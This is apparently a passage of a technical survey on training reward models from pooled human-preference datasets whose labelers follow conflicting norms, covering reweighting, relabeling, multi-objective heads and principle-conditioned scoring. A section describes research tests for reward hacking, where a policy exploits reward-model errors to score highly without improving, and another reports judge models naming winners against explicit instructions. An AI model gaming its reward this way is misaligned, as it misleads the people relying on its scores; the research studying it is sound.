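Without pairs labeled by both sources, it is hard to tell why HelpSteer3's two vendors graded so differently. A developer can often run an AI judge on an anchor set of a few hundred shared pairs, but usually can't reach the crowdworkers who labeled an old dataset.

A reward model can also link sources through features their responses share, to the extent that both sets of labelers value those features equally. For example, if they value clarity equally and both sources contain clear and unclear answers, how strongly each source's labels favor clear answers indicates that source's temperature.

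#### Estimating temperatures from data

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) fits a model of this kind, but its temperature depends on the annotator instead of the dataset. Each response's score is a weighted sum of features from a language model, and each annotator's temperature is a weighted sum of characteristics such as age and education. The paper fixes one term of the temperature in advance, because otherwise doubling every temperature and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

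Training alternates between improving the scores with the temperatures fixed and improving the temperatures with the scores fixed. Each subproblem is convex, so it has no false minima, but the joint problem may not be convex. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the method approaches the true values, up to sampling error, if it starts close enough to them.

A developer could use this method on a pool by replacing the annotator's characteristics with the name of the source. The proof would then be harder to apply, because it requires that whatever sets the temperature be only weakly related to the responses being compared. That is plausible within one dataset, where people of all ages may judge similar responses, but in a pool each source usually has its own prompts and responses.

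Liu, Lu and Sun applied the method to 42,306 pairs from PRISM. Compared with a baseline group, temperatures were 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret the temperature as a measure of rationality. But the model has only one set of scores, so a group that consistently applies a different norm would also get a low temperature. They did not compare the method with a single shared temperature on real data, so it is unclear how much the extra temperatures improved the scores.

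The method also gives a confidence interval for each score gap. In one example, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so Liu, Lu and Sun counted the comparison as a tie. The interval reflects only sampling error, so with enough labels it would become very narrow around the gap of 0.12 in the lock example, even though the two sources strongly disagree.

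#### Conflicts that look like noise

No positive temperature can remove an order conflict, and fitting one makes the conflict look like noise. Suppose the scores put a gap of 2 between the responses in every pair. A source's labelers choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time on 80% of the pairs, and the lower-scoring one 88% of the time on the other 20%. Overall, they choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, so the best-fitting temperature is 0.49. The distracted restaurant critic has nearly the same temperature relative to the careful one, even though those two critics never disagreed about the order.

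Fitting a separate temperature for each type of prompt can expose the problem. If all the disputed pairs in this example came from one type of prompt, the source would have a temperature of −1 there and 1 everywhere else. Liu, Lu and Sun allow negative temperatures and attribute them to non-expert or adversarial labelers, but a careful labeler with a different norm would also produce them.

A single temperature can't always describe an annotator, even when the errors are genuine noise. An annotator who flips a coin on 20% of pairs, as in the model of carelessness that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, picks even an obviously better answer only 90% of the time. The best-fitting temperature is then 0.78 on pairs with a score gap of 1 and 0.51 on pairs with a score gap of 4.

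Consistent labelers also keep their extra influence when the temperatures are correct. For a gap of half a point, each of the AI judge's labels carries about seven times as much information as a volunteer's. Weighting the labels this way makes sense only if both groups follow the same norm.

### Weights that reduce the pull between sources

Reweighting multiplies each source's loss by a weight. Ordinary pooling implicitly weights each source by its share of the data, so changing the weights can reverse the ranking in the lock example, just as changing the shares did. A developer can use the weights to choose which source's ranking the reward follows, but no weights make it match both.

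MORE, the method that Zeng and colleagues developed for their five-source pool, recalculates the weights for every batch of training data:

$$L = \sum_s \lambda_s L_s, \qquad \lambda_s \ge 0, \quad \sum_s \lambda_s = 1.$$

Each batch contains pairs from every source. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each source, but only for the network's small last layer, to save time. It then looks for the weights $\lambda_s$ that make the combined gradient as small as possible, and uses them in the loss that updates the whole model.

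Suppose two sources both push the model to reward accuracy with strength 1. The first also pushes it to reward length with strength 2, and the second to penalize length with strength 1. With equal weights, the combined gradient has strength 1 toward accuracy and 0.5 toward length. The combined gradient is smallest when the first source has weight 1/3 and the second 2/3, which cancels the push on length and leaves accuracy at full strength. Zeng and colleagues describe this weighting as learning the reward that the sources share while limiting the "drift" that each one adds.

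MORE tends to give lower weights to sources with larger gradients. These are often the sources whose labels the model predicts worst, either because the labels are noisy or because they follow an unusual norm. When sources disagree on a question, their gradients can cancel completely, leaving the score unchanged. MORE can therefore reduce the effect of a conflict on training, but it can't determine which source is right.

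The table compares MORE with ordinary pooling on HH-RLHF in more detail. Zeng and colleagues made each policy by fine-tuning a copy of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on the responses that one reward model scored highest out of four. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Reward model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Policy perplexity, helpfulness | Policy perplexity, harmlessness |
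|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Pooled | 64.8% | 0.0177 | 15.30 | 8.22 |
| Pythia 1.4B | MORE | 64.3% | 0.0109 | 12.68 | 8.42 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Pooled | 66.6% | 0.0145 | 16.76 | 8.42 |
| Pythia 2.8B | MORE | 65.9% | 0.0078 | 13.14 | 10.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | Pooled | 72.4% | 0.0284 | 16.93 | 8.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | MORE | 72.3% | 0.0143 | 11.97 | 9.96 |

At all three sizes, MORE lowered calibration error with little loss of accuracy, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy more often than the other one. But perplexity improved only for helpfulness and got worse for harmlessness at all three sizes. By that measure, MORE may have shifted the balance toward helpfulness, which an overall win rate would not reveal.

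Zeng and colleagues attribute the better policies to better calibration. That explanation is doubtful for this experiment, because picking the best of four responses depends only on their order. Shrinking all the gaps between scores by the same factor would have improved calibration without changing which responses were picked, so MORE must also have ranked some responses differently. Across reward models trained with MORE on two to five sources, lower calibration error went with better policies, but the models with lower error had also learned from more sources. Reinforcement learning would test the explanation better, because the size of the gaps matters there.

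### Weights learned from a target set

MORE has no outside standard for deciding which labels are useful. The method of Driss and colleagues uses a small target set of trusted preference pairs and gives more weight to the training labels that help the reward model predict the preferences in that set.

The algorithm starts with equal weights and trains the reward model for a while. It then measures the loss on the target set and calculates how giving each training pair slightly more weight would have changed that loss. It raises the weights of pairs that would have reduced the loss and lowers the weights of pairs that would have increased it, to a minimum of zero. Training continues with the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

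The calculation is easiest to see for a single training step. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training pair $i$, $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the target loss $L'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size, then the effect of the pair's weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i} \approx -\alpha\, g_i \cdot g_{\text{target}}.$$

A pair gains weight when training on it moves the model in the same direction as training on the target set would. Driss and colleagues usually calculate the effect over about 5–10% of a training run, because looking only one step ahead worked much worse. This requires several complete training runs. In one comparison of compute use, the method became worthwhile after about four runs.

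They compared it with selection methods, which estimate how much each training pair helps with the target and keep only the most useful pairs. All the methods trained on about 155,000 Arena votes, with science, mathematics and coding comparisons as the target. On held-out comparisons of the same kind, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, against 0.619 for TRAK, the best selection method. (The loss of 0.557 mentioned earlier came from a separate test.)

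When the selection methods kept only a small part of the data, the remaining preferences were skewed toward longer responses, which probably led the reward model to use length as a shortcut. An automatic filter can therefore unintentionally change a pool's effective norm.

A developer with trusted pairs could also simply train on them. Driss and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed total of technical pairs between ordinary training and the target set, alongside about 33,000 Arena votes. At every total they tested, loss was lowest when only 250 pairs went to the target set and the rest went to training.

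#### The target set decides whose norm wins

In the lock example, if the safety labelers provide the target set, training labels that favor the refusal over the full instructions will gain weight, and labels that favor the instructions will lose weight, possibly down to zero. If the helpfulness labelers provide the target set, the same algorithm will do the opposite on the same pool. If both groups contribute, the algorithm will search for weights that best predict their mixed labels, which brings back the compromise the developer was trying to avoid.

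The target for choosing weights can also be a ranking of language models instead of preference labels. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues ranked language models by the average score of their responses and chose the training weights to match the ranking implied by Arena votes. The training labels were the same in each case, but the median correlation between the two rankings, measured on models held out from training, was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights chosen to predict individual votes, and 0.95 with weights chosen to match the ranking.

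Driss and colleagues also learned a rule that calculates a pair's weight from embeddings of the prompt and the two responses. The rule has 4,609 parameters regardless of the pool's size, and it still improved reward models when applied to votes it was not trained on. Because it takes the preferred and rejected responses as separate inputs, it could learn, for example, to give less weight to labels that favor refusals, and it would also do this in data collected later.

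Few people would object if experts' judgments of a proof overruled casual votes. But for questions such as when to refuse or how long an answer should be, choosing a target set of a few thousand pairs amounts to a policy decision, so its labelers need written instructions at least as careful as those for the main datasets. Driss and colleagues' main results cover only the reward models' losses and rankings, so it is still unclear how a language model trained on these scores would behave.

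### Relabeling the pool to one norm

A developer can also remove or reverse a conflicting label instead of giving it less weight. The largest public example is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them to train a series of reward models.

They first tested the existing datasets without relabeling, training one reward model on each dataset and another on all of them combined. The table shows some of the results. The middle column gives results on a benchmark of Arena votes, which is also one of the seven benchmarks in the average.

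| Training data | Arena votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B mixture (best average) | 63.1 | 69.4 |
| All datasets combined | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| Arena (100,000 votes) | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-teaming | 41.9 | 44.8 |

Combining all the datasets was barely better than using UltraFeedback alone, and slightly worse than using the best existing dataset, itself a mixture. The scores also depend on whether the training data and the benchmark follow the same norm. Arena votes were the best training data for predicting other Arena votes but did poorly on average. The harmlessness data predicted Arena votes worse than chance, as expected if Arena voters dislike refusals, so its low average does not necessarily mean that its labelers were careless.

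#### How the relabeling works

The first stage handled about a million pairs. For each pair, language models described the task, estimated how objective and how controversial the choice was, and wrote a guideline for judging it. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then checked a subset under a detailed protocol, using search engines and AI assistants to verify facts and code. Their verified labels formed the "gold" set.

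Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the gold set to find pairs that the current reward model ranked incorrectly, then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs, using up to eight similar examples with human-verified labels as a guide. The reward model then trained on the new labels, and the cycle ran eight times.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. It used the best reward model from the first stage, another reward model trained only on human-verified labels, and the language-model judges. A pair could stay if its original label agreed with the model trained on human-verified labels and with either the judges or the other reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tried adding the discarded pairs back with their labels reversed.

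They measured the effect of each step on an early version of the pool with 16 million pairs. The figures are average benchmark scores.

| Treatment of the labels | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Discard pairs that fail the checks | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Also reverse and reuse failed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Discard, with no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Discard and reverse, with no human guidance | 70.5 | 74.5 |

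Adding more unchecked data hardly helped. Human-guided filtering raised the score by 8 points, and reversing the failed labels added another 4, but most of the gain disappeared without human guidance. In a smaller test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points, while labels from those who followed the full protocol improved it by 3.2. Much of this difference may come from better fact-checking, but the protocol also gave all its annotators the same standard for each pair.

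The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, or 88.6 with the reversed labels included. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The new reward model also produced a better policy: a Llama 3.1 model trained with it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model.

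#### What the benchmark scores leave open

These results make a good case for relabeling. On a benchmark that tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the model trained with reversed labels scored 86.2% and 86.6%, while GPT-4o scored 63.9% and 68.2%. A single score can evidently do well on both, at least when its training labels follow a consistent standard for when to help and when to refuse. But GPT-4 rated the responses in both sections, so the test labels may also follow a single standard. The results therefore don't show that one score would satisfy both Arena voters and HH-RLHF's labelers when they disagree about the same request.

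The benefit of reversing labels is similarly ambiguous. A rejected label may be a mistake, such as a vote for a wrong answer to a math problem, or an accurate record of a preference under a different norm. Reversing either kind raises the benchmark score if the benchmark follows the new norm. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the pipeline kept and 92% of those it reversed. This suggests that the pipeline reproduces its human reviewers' judgments well, but not that the original labelers failed to follow their own instructions.

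Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded pairs may be useful, and that their protocol may miss minority preferences because annotators follow a guideline for each pair instead of their own taste. The annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The gold set is therefore probably least reliable on the subjective questions where norms differ most. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues relabeled part of the gold set with their full method, the new labels matched the old ones on 93% of objective pairs but only 84% of subjective ones.

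Leaving the conflicts in place also has a drawback. In early experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting, though they did not study this in depth. A likely explanation is that opposite labels cancel out on the substance of a response, leaving only the cues that the winning responses still share.

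Relabeling avoids this by making the labels consistent, but it also hides the disagreement. Suppose the gold labels favor full instructions in the lock example. The pipeline would reverse most of the safety source's labels on that prompt, and an evenly split pool would become almost unanimous. The reward model would strongly favor full instructions, and its training labels would no longer show the original split. Developers can preserve this information by storing the original label and source next to each new label. Counting the reversals by source and type of prompt would help show whether relabeling mostly corrected scattered mistakes or overruled one group of labelers.

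## Giving each norm its own score

Relabeling makes a pool consistent by overruling some of its labelers. A developer who knows which source each label came from can instead train a multi-objective reward model, which learns a separate score for each norm. The model can then rank a refusal first by the safety norm and last by the helpfulness norm.

### One network, several outputs

An ordinary reward model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features, and combines them into a score using one set of weights. A multi-objective model uses the same features with a different set of weights for each norm:

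$$r_k(x,y) = w_k^\top f(x,y)$$

Here $f$ is the shared network and $w_k$ holds the weights of output $k$, often called a head. An extra output adds only a few thousand weights to a network that may have billions, and one pass through the network produces all the scores.

Each label enters the loss only through the output for its own norm. If label $i$ prefers response $a_i$ to response $b_i$ under norm $k_i$, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

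$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_{k_i}(x_i,a_i) - r_{k_i}(x_i,b_i)\big).$$

In the lock example, a helpfulness label that favors the full instructions over the refusal raises the instructions' helpfulness score relative to the refusal's and does not change the safety weights. With enough labels, each output approaches its source's scores, apart from an added constant. The model then predicts each source's labels as accurately as the noise in those labels allows.

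Every label still changes the shared features, which is the main difference from Llama 2's two separate reward models. For example, what the network learns about factual errors from a large source can improve its scores for a small one. But if the network is too small to hold the features that every norm needs, fitting one source will again worsen the fit to others.

### Choices, ratings and levels

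The Bradley-Terry loss suits sources that record only choices, such as HH-RLHF and Arena. If a source has ratings, the developer can use regression, which trains an output to predict the rating by minimizing squared error. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue for regression because turning ratings into choices discards information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Predicted ratings also have a fixed scale, so they can be compared across prompts, while Bradley-Terry scores only have meaning relative to other responses to the same prompt. The drawback is that regression treats a 4 from every rater as equivalent, even though people use rating scales differently.

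A third option treats each rating level as a category. In *MOSLIM*, Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025) trained a model to classify how helpful, honest or harmless a response is. Their 72-billion-parameter model was correct 96% of the time with the coarsest categories but 38% with the finest. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since guessing gets harder with more levels. The loss ignores the order of the levels, so it penalizes confusing a 4 with a 5 as heavily as confusing a 1 with a 5.

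### Attributes with the same name

Many datasets rate "helpfulness", but training one output on all of those ratings would pool the datasets again. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer with ten outputs, five for each dataset. People had rated HelpSteer's responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback's for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction following and overall quality. The model therefore has two helpfulness outputs, one for each set of ratings.

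Each output can score any response, including those from the other dataset. UltraFeedback has no verbosity ratings, so Wang, Lin and colleagues used the output trained on HelpSteer to estimate the verbosity of UltraFeedback's responses. This assumes that what the output learned from HelpSteer also holds for UltraFeedback.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues extended the design in ArmoRM, a model with 19 outputs trained on eight datasets with about 585,000 rated responses. They considered merging similar attributes, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, but kept them separate because different judges had applied different rubrics. The one exception is a small mathematics dataset that shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following output.

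Most responses have ratings for only a few of the 19 attributes. If $K_i$ is the set of attributes that someone rated for response $i$, and $t_{ik}$ is the rating, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \sum_{k \in K_i} \big(r_k(x_i,y_i) - t_{ik}\big)^2.$$

A HelpSteer response trains five outputs and has no effect on the other 14. Filling in the missing ratings with zeros would teach the model that every HelpSteer response is dangerous, because ArmoRM's safety output uses 0 for "unsafe". Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1, since HelpSteer's scale runs from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's goes up to 10. This matches the ends of the scales, but a 0.75 from a HelpSteer annotator may still mean something different from a 0.75 from GPT-4.

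### A gate that weights the outputs by prompt

Ranking responses requires a single score for each one, so ArmoRM combines its outputs using weights from a small extra network called a gate. The gate takes only the prompt as input and assigns each output a weight. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum of the outputs. The gate should give the safety output a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a mathematics question.

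Most of the 19 outputs were biased toward long responses, and because the weights couldn't be negative, the final score would have had the same bias. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted output was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of preference pairs, while the ordinary reward model whose network it reused scored 83.6. A model with 340 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. ArmoRM also added new training data, the gate and the correction for length, so it is unclear how much of its gain over the ordinary model came from separating the outputs.

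ArmoRM also pools preference data at two stages. Its network came from the Bradley-Terry model that Dong and colleagues had trained on pooled preferences, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept it frozen while they fitted the new outputs. If pooled training had blurred a distinction between norms, that distinction would have been hard to recover from the frozen network. They then trained the gate's weights on about a million pairs from ten datasets, including UltraFeedback, SHP, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, again with no record of which dataset each pair came from.

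Such a gate can reproduce the original compromise. Suppose the helpfulness and safety outputs are perfect in the lock example, and the gate learns from an equal pool of both sources' labels. It would give helpfulness a weight of about 0.59, and the final scores would be 0.53 for the full instructions, 0.59 for the partial answer and 0.65 for the refusal. The pooled score had the same tiny gaps. The developer can still look at the separate outputs and choose different weights, but that means deciding which norm matters more.

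### Training on choices and ratings together

Choices are much easier to collect than ratings of several attributes, so outputs trained only on ratings tend to be weak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined the two. Their model has one Bradley-Terry output for overall preference and several regression outputs for attributes, all attached to the same network:

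$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r_0(x,a) - r_0(x,b))\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(r_k(x,y) - t_k\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term uses preference pairs, with $a$ as the preferred response. The second uses rated responses, which can come from a different dataset with different prompts.

#### The link between the two losses

One loss concerns probabilities and the other concerns squared errors, so it isn't obvious that training on both should help either. Zhang and colleagues connect them through the logistic function, whose slope is never more than 1/4. An error in a score gap can therefore change the predicted probability by at most a quarter as much, which leads to

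$$\text{average error in predicted probability} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{2 \times \text{mean squared error of the scores}}.$$

If scores are typically off by 0.4, the mean squared error is 0.16 and the predicted probabilities are off by at most 14 percentage points on average, so accurate scores guarantee accurate preferences. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on both kinds of data lowers the squared error of both kinds of output, because each dataset provides information about the same shared network. The proof assumes that a single setting of the network is right for both. That is plausible for a large network, but a small one may not have room for all the different features that conflicting norms may need.

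Another theorem concerns the average of the attribute scores, $r_m$. It gives this average a lower limit that rises with the overall preference score, $r_0$:

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_0(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that overall preference and the attribute ratings are positively correlated, so that $c$ isn't negative. This is reasonable for correctness and coherence, which most people want in an answer, but doubtful for helpfulness and safety on dangerous requests, where improving one often worsens the other. The proof also requires the features to be bounded, which means that some value of $\varepsilon$ satisfies the inequality for any data. The limit is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

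#### Tests against reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a policy finds responses that score highly without being better. To test for it, Zhang and colleagues optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model and judged its responses with a separate "gold" reward model. If the score from the first model keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the first model. They ran some tests with reinforcement learning and others by picking the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses.

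In the harder version, the prompts came from a different dataset than the reward model's training data. The jointly trained model's gold score kept rising in both tests. Two earlier methods for preventing reward hacking each failed one of the tests. Training the preference model and the attribute model separately and averaging their scores worked well in reinforcement learning. But the averaged score was worse than the preference model alone at picking the best response, because the attribute model was too weak.

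The policy did about as well when Zhang and colleagues ignored the attribute outputs and used only the overall preference score, so the ratings must have helped mainly by improving the shared features. A developer who wants one score could still benefit from training on attribute ratings. The advantage may shrink with better models, though. When the reward models used a 7-billion-parameter network, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts. The gold model also produces a single score, so these tests could not show whether the policy respected several conflicting norms.

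#### A 7B model against a 70B model

A jointly trained 7-billion-parameter model with a gate like ArmoRM's averaged 89.0 on RewardBench, while a 70-billion-parameter multi-objective model averaged 88.8. Both used the same 20,000 rated responses from HelpSteer2, but the smaller model also learned from 40,000 preference pairs. The 0.2-point lead means little by itself, though matching a model ten times larger is impressive.

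Comparisons on the same network are more informative. The table shows RewardBench averages for the attribute outputs, trained alone or together with the preference output.

| Network | Ratings | Preference pairs added | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
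| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

The preference output improved too. On Gemma 2B, its score rose from 64.2 to 71.0 with HelpSteer2's ratings and from 68.2 to 72.8 with UltraFeedback's. Joint training always used more data than training alone, so these gains show that training on one kind of label can improve predictions of the other, but not that combining the two losses helps beyond adding data.

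Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, found a similar advantage in a model that judges answers to questions about images. They compared three designs on pairs with a clear difference in quality. A model with a single output chose correctly 79.1% of the time. Training the helpfulness and harmlessness outputs first, then freezing them and adding a network to combine them, as ArmoRM does, gave 85.5%. Training all the parts together gave 96.3%. GPT-4o had scored every response for both helpfulness and harmlessness and suggested how to weight them, whereas pooled datasets rarely have such complete labels.

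### When each norm has its own prompts

A developer can train a separate reward output on each half of HH-RLHF, but the halves contain different kinds of prompt. The helpfulness output therefore has no training labels that show what a helpfulness labeler would choose on a dangerous prompt. This is a problem because the conflict between the norms matters most when both outputs have to score the same request.

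*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a problem of causal inference. The labeler's goal affects both the prompt and the choice of response, so the data can't show how someone with the same goal would choose on a different kind of prompt. A medical study would have the same problem if every older patient got one drug and every younger patient got another. Separating the effects requires overlap, meaning that each group of labelers must sometimes judge each kind of example.

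They tested this on an extended version of HH-RLHF, in which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels so that each pair had a choice under both norms. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then controlled the overlap with one parameter:

$$\rho = P(\text{the prompt comes from the half that matches the labeler's goal})$$

At $\rho = 1$, the data look like the original HH-RLHF, and the prompt type fully determines the norm. At $\rho = 0.5$, the prompt type and the norm are unrelated. Every training set had 30,000 pairs, with the same number of labels for each norm.

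They compared three designs, all of which knew the norm behind each label:

- The base model received the norm as an extra input and had a single output.
- The multihead model had a separate output for each norm on top of shared features.
- The adversarial model added a second network that tried to guess the norm from the shared features. Training pushed the features to make this guess fail, so that they would carry less information about the type of prompt.

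The table shows accuracy on new pairs labeled under the norm that didn't match the prompt type. The last column gives the multihead model's accuracy when the norm and prompt type did match.

| $\rho$ | Pairs labeled by the other norm | Base | Multihead | Adversarial | Multihead, matching norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 67.9% |
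| 0.8 | 20% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.0% |

Without overlap, every design was barely better than guessing on the other norm's prompts, and the more elaborate ones did slightly worse. No architecture can solve this reliably, because two helpfulness outputs that agree on every ordinary request fit the training labels equally well, even if they rank responses to dangerous requests in opposite orders.

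Even a few cross-labeled pairs help. When 3,000 of the 30,000 pairs had labels from the other norm, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points. At 15,000, it had gained 10.2 points, while accuracy on matching pairs had fallen by only about 2. Architecture mattered once there was some overlap. The adversarial model with 6,000 cross-labeled pairs beat the base model with 15,000. But it needed those pairs to improve, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changing how people collect data is more promising than changing the network.

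The exact numbers may not carry over to current reward models, because the added labels were artificial and the researchers trained only small networks on fixed features from Llama 3 8B. A stronger model might already have a reasonable estimate of what "helpful" means on a dangerous request, but that estimate would still come from its earlier training, not from the source's labelers.

Attributes within one dataset can cause similar trouble if they nearly always occur together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a single score on UltraFeedback pairs whose labels depended on truthfulness and instruction following. As the correlation between the two rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on test pairs similar to the training pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to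 57.8%. A separate output for truthfulness could likewise do well on test pairs similar to its training data while mostly measuring something else.

With several datasets, a labeling budget is therefore best spent on labeling pairs from one source under another source's norm. The sample labeled to check for conflict already consists of such pairs, and any not needed for testing can be used for training. PKU-SafeRLHF already labels every pair under both of its norms, while HelpSteer3 leaves out unsafe prompts and so has almost no overlap with a safety source.

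### Writing the norm into the prompt

A model can also take the norm as text input, along with the prompt and response, so the score becomes $r(\text{norm}, x, y)$. It should rank the full lock-picking instructions first when the norm is "answer every question completely", and the refusal first when the norm is "do not help people bypass locks". Unlike a model with a fixed set of outputs, it might also apply a norm that was not in its training data.

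In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a principle, reason in writing about a set of responses, and then score and rank them. They wrote 200 principles about the content, logic, structure, style and tone of responses, using 150 for training and 50 for a benchmark called RABench. Four language models ranked the responses under each principle, and their consensus served as the correct answer. Two people then checked every ranking in the benchmark, but nobody checked the training data.

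| Model | Accuracy on unseen principles |
|---|---|
| Three ordinary reward models | 63.0–71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

The model without principles got 67.4% of the benchmark right, presumably because some responses are better under almost any principle. Reading the principle added 14.5 points. GPT-4.1 had some advantage because it was one of the four models used to determine the correct answers.

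A written norm can also override a reward model's bias toward detailed answers. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where a short correct answer competes with a detailed but wrong one, a leading reward model from Skywork scored 52.6%. RewardAnything scored 84.4% when instructed to put factual accuracy above length and presentation. RewardAnything also reasons before scoring, which the Skywork model does not, so the instruction probably accounts for only part of the difference.

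Yu and colleagues wrote their principles first and generated labels to match. For *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from human labelers' comments on 40,821 pairs of responses. A language model extracted principles from these comments, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", and recorded whether the response satisfied each one. It had to quote the words that supported each principle. The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of the extractions, and a majority of the volunteers agreed with 88.9% of the sample.

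The resulting reward models predict, yes or no, whether a response satisfies a given principle. They outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on comparable data and scored 86.2% on RM-Bench. Because the principles come from the labelers' own reasons, they should match the labels better than a general instruction sheet would. However, if one annotator cared about safety and the other two didn't mention it, the strict filter removed the safety principle from the training data.

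### When the written norm is not the one labelers applied

A developer who attaches each source's instructions to its labels assumes that the labelers followed them. This can go wrong with SHP, whose norm someone might describe as "choose the more helpful comment". Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that on some Reddit forums the top comment is often the funniest, so a model trained on these labels with that text will learn that "helpful" partly means "funny". If HelpSteer3's description uses the same words, the error will also affect scores under HelpSteer3's norm. With identical descriptions, the model can separate the two sources only by their prompts and responses, as in ordinary pooling. Adding the source's name to the text would let the model learn what each group of labelers actually did. ArmoRM keeps two helpfulness outputs for the same reason.

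If every pair from a source has the same description, the model can also learn to use the description only to identify the source, ignoring its meaning. Editing a sentence in the description may then have unpredictable effects. To learn that the wording matters, the model needs examples in which the same responses are ranked differently under different norms, so the overlap requirement applies here too. The base model in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment received the norm as an input, but it also failed on the other norm's prompts when there was no overlap.

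#### Norms that leave the winner open

Even honest instructions are often incomplete. "Be helpful and safe" does not determine whether the full lock-picking instructions should beat the refusal. Pan, Xia and colleagues (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026) studied how language models handle such cases. They gave six open models a list showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The models could name a winner only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each response was better on some criterion, the models had to call the comparison undetermined.

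All six models got every clear case right, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 undetermined cases. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and that response always won on more criteria. The instructions had explicitly forbidden choosing a winner by counting criteria.

Models that reason before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments on such lists. Actual responses were harder to judge, and on 400 comparisons with no stated way to trade off the criteria, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner without stating its assumption 29.8% of the time. A reward model given an incomplete norm will probably fill the gap with a priority that may differ from the labelers'. A usable norm therefore has to specify which aim takes priority when two conflict, as HelpSteer3's guidelines do.

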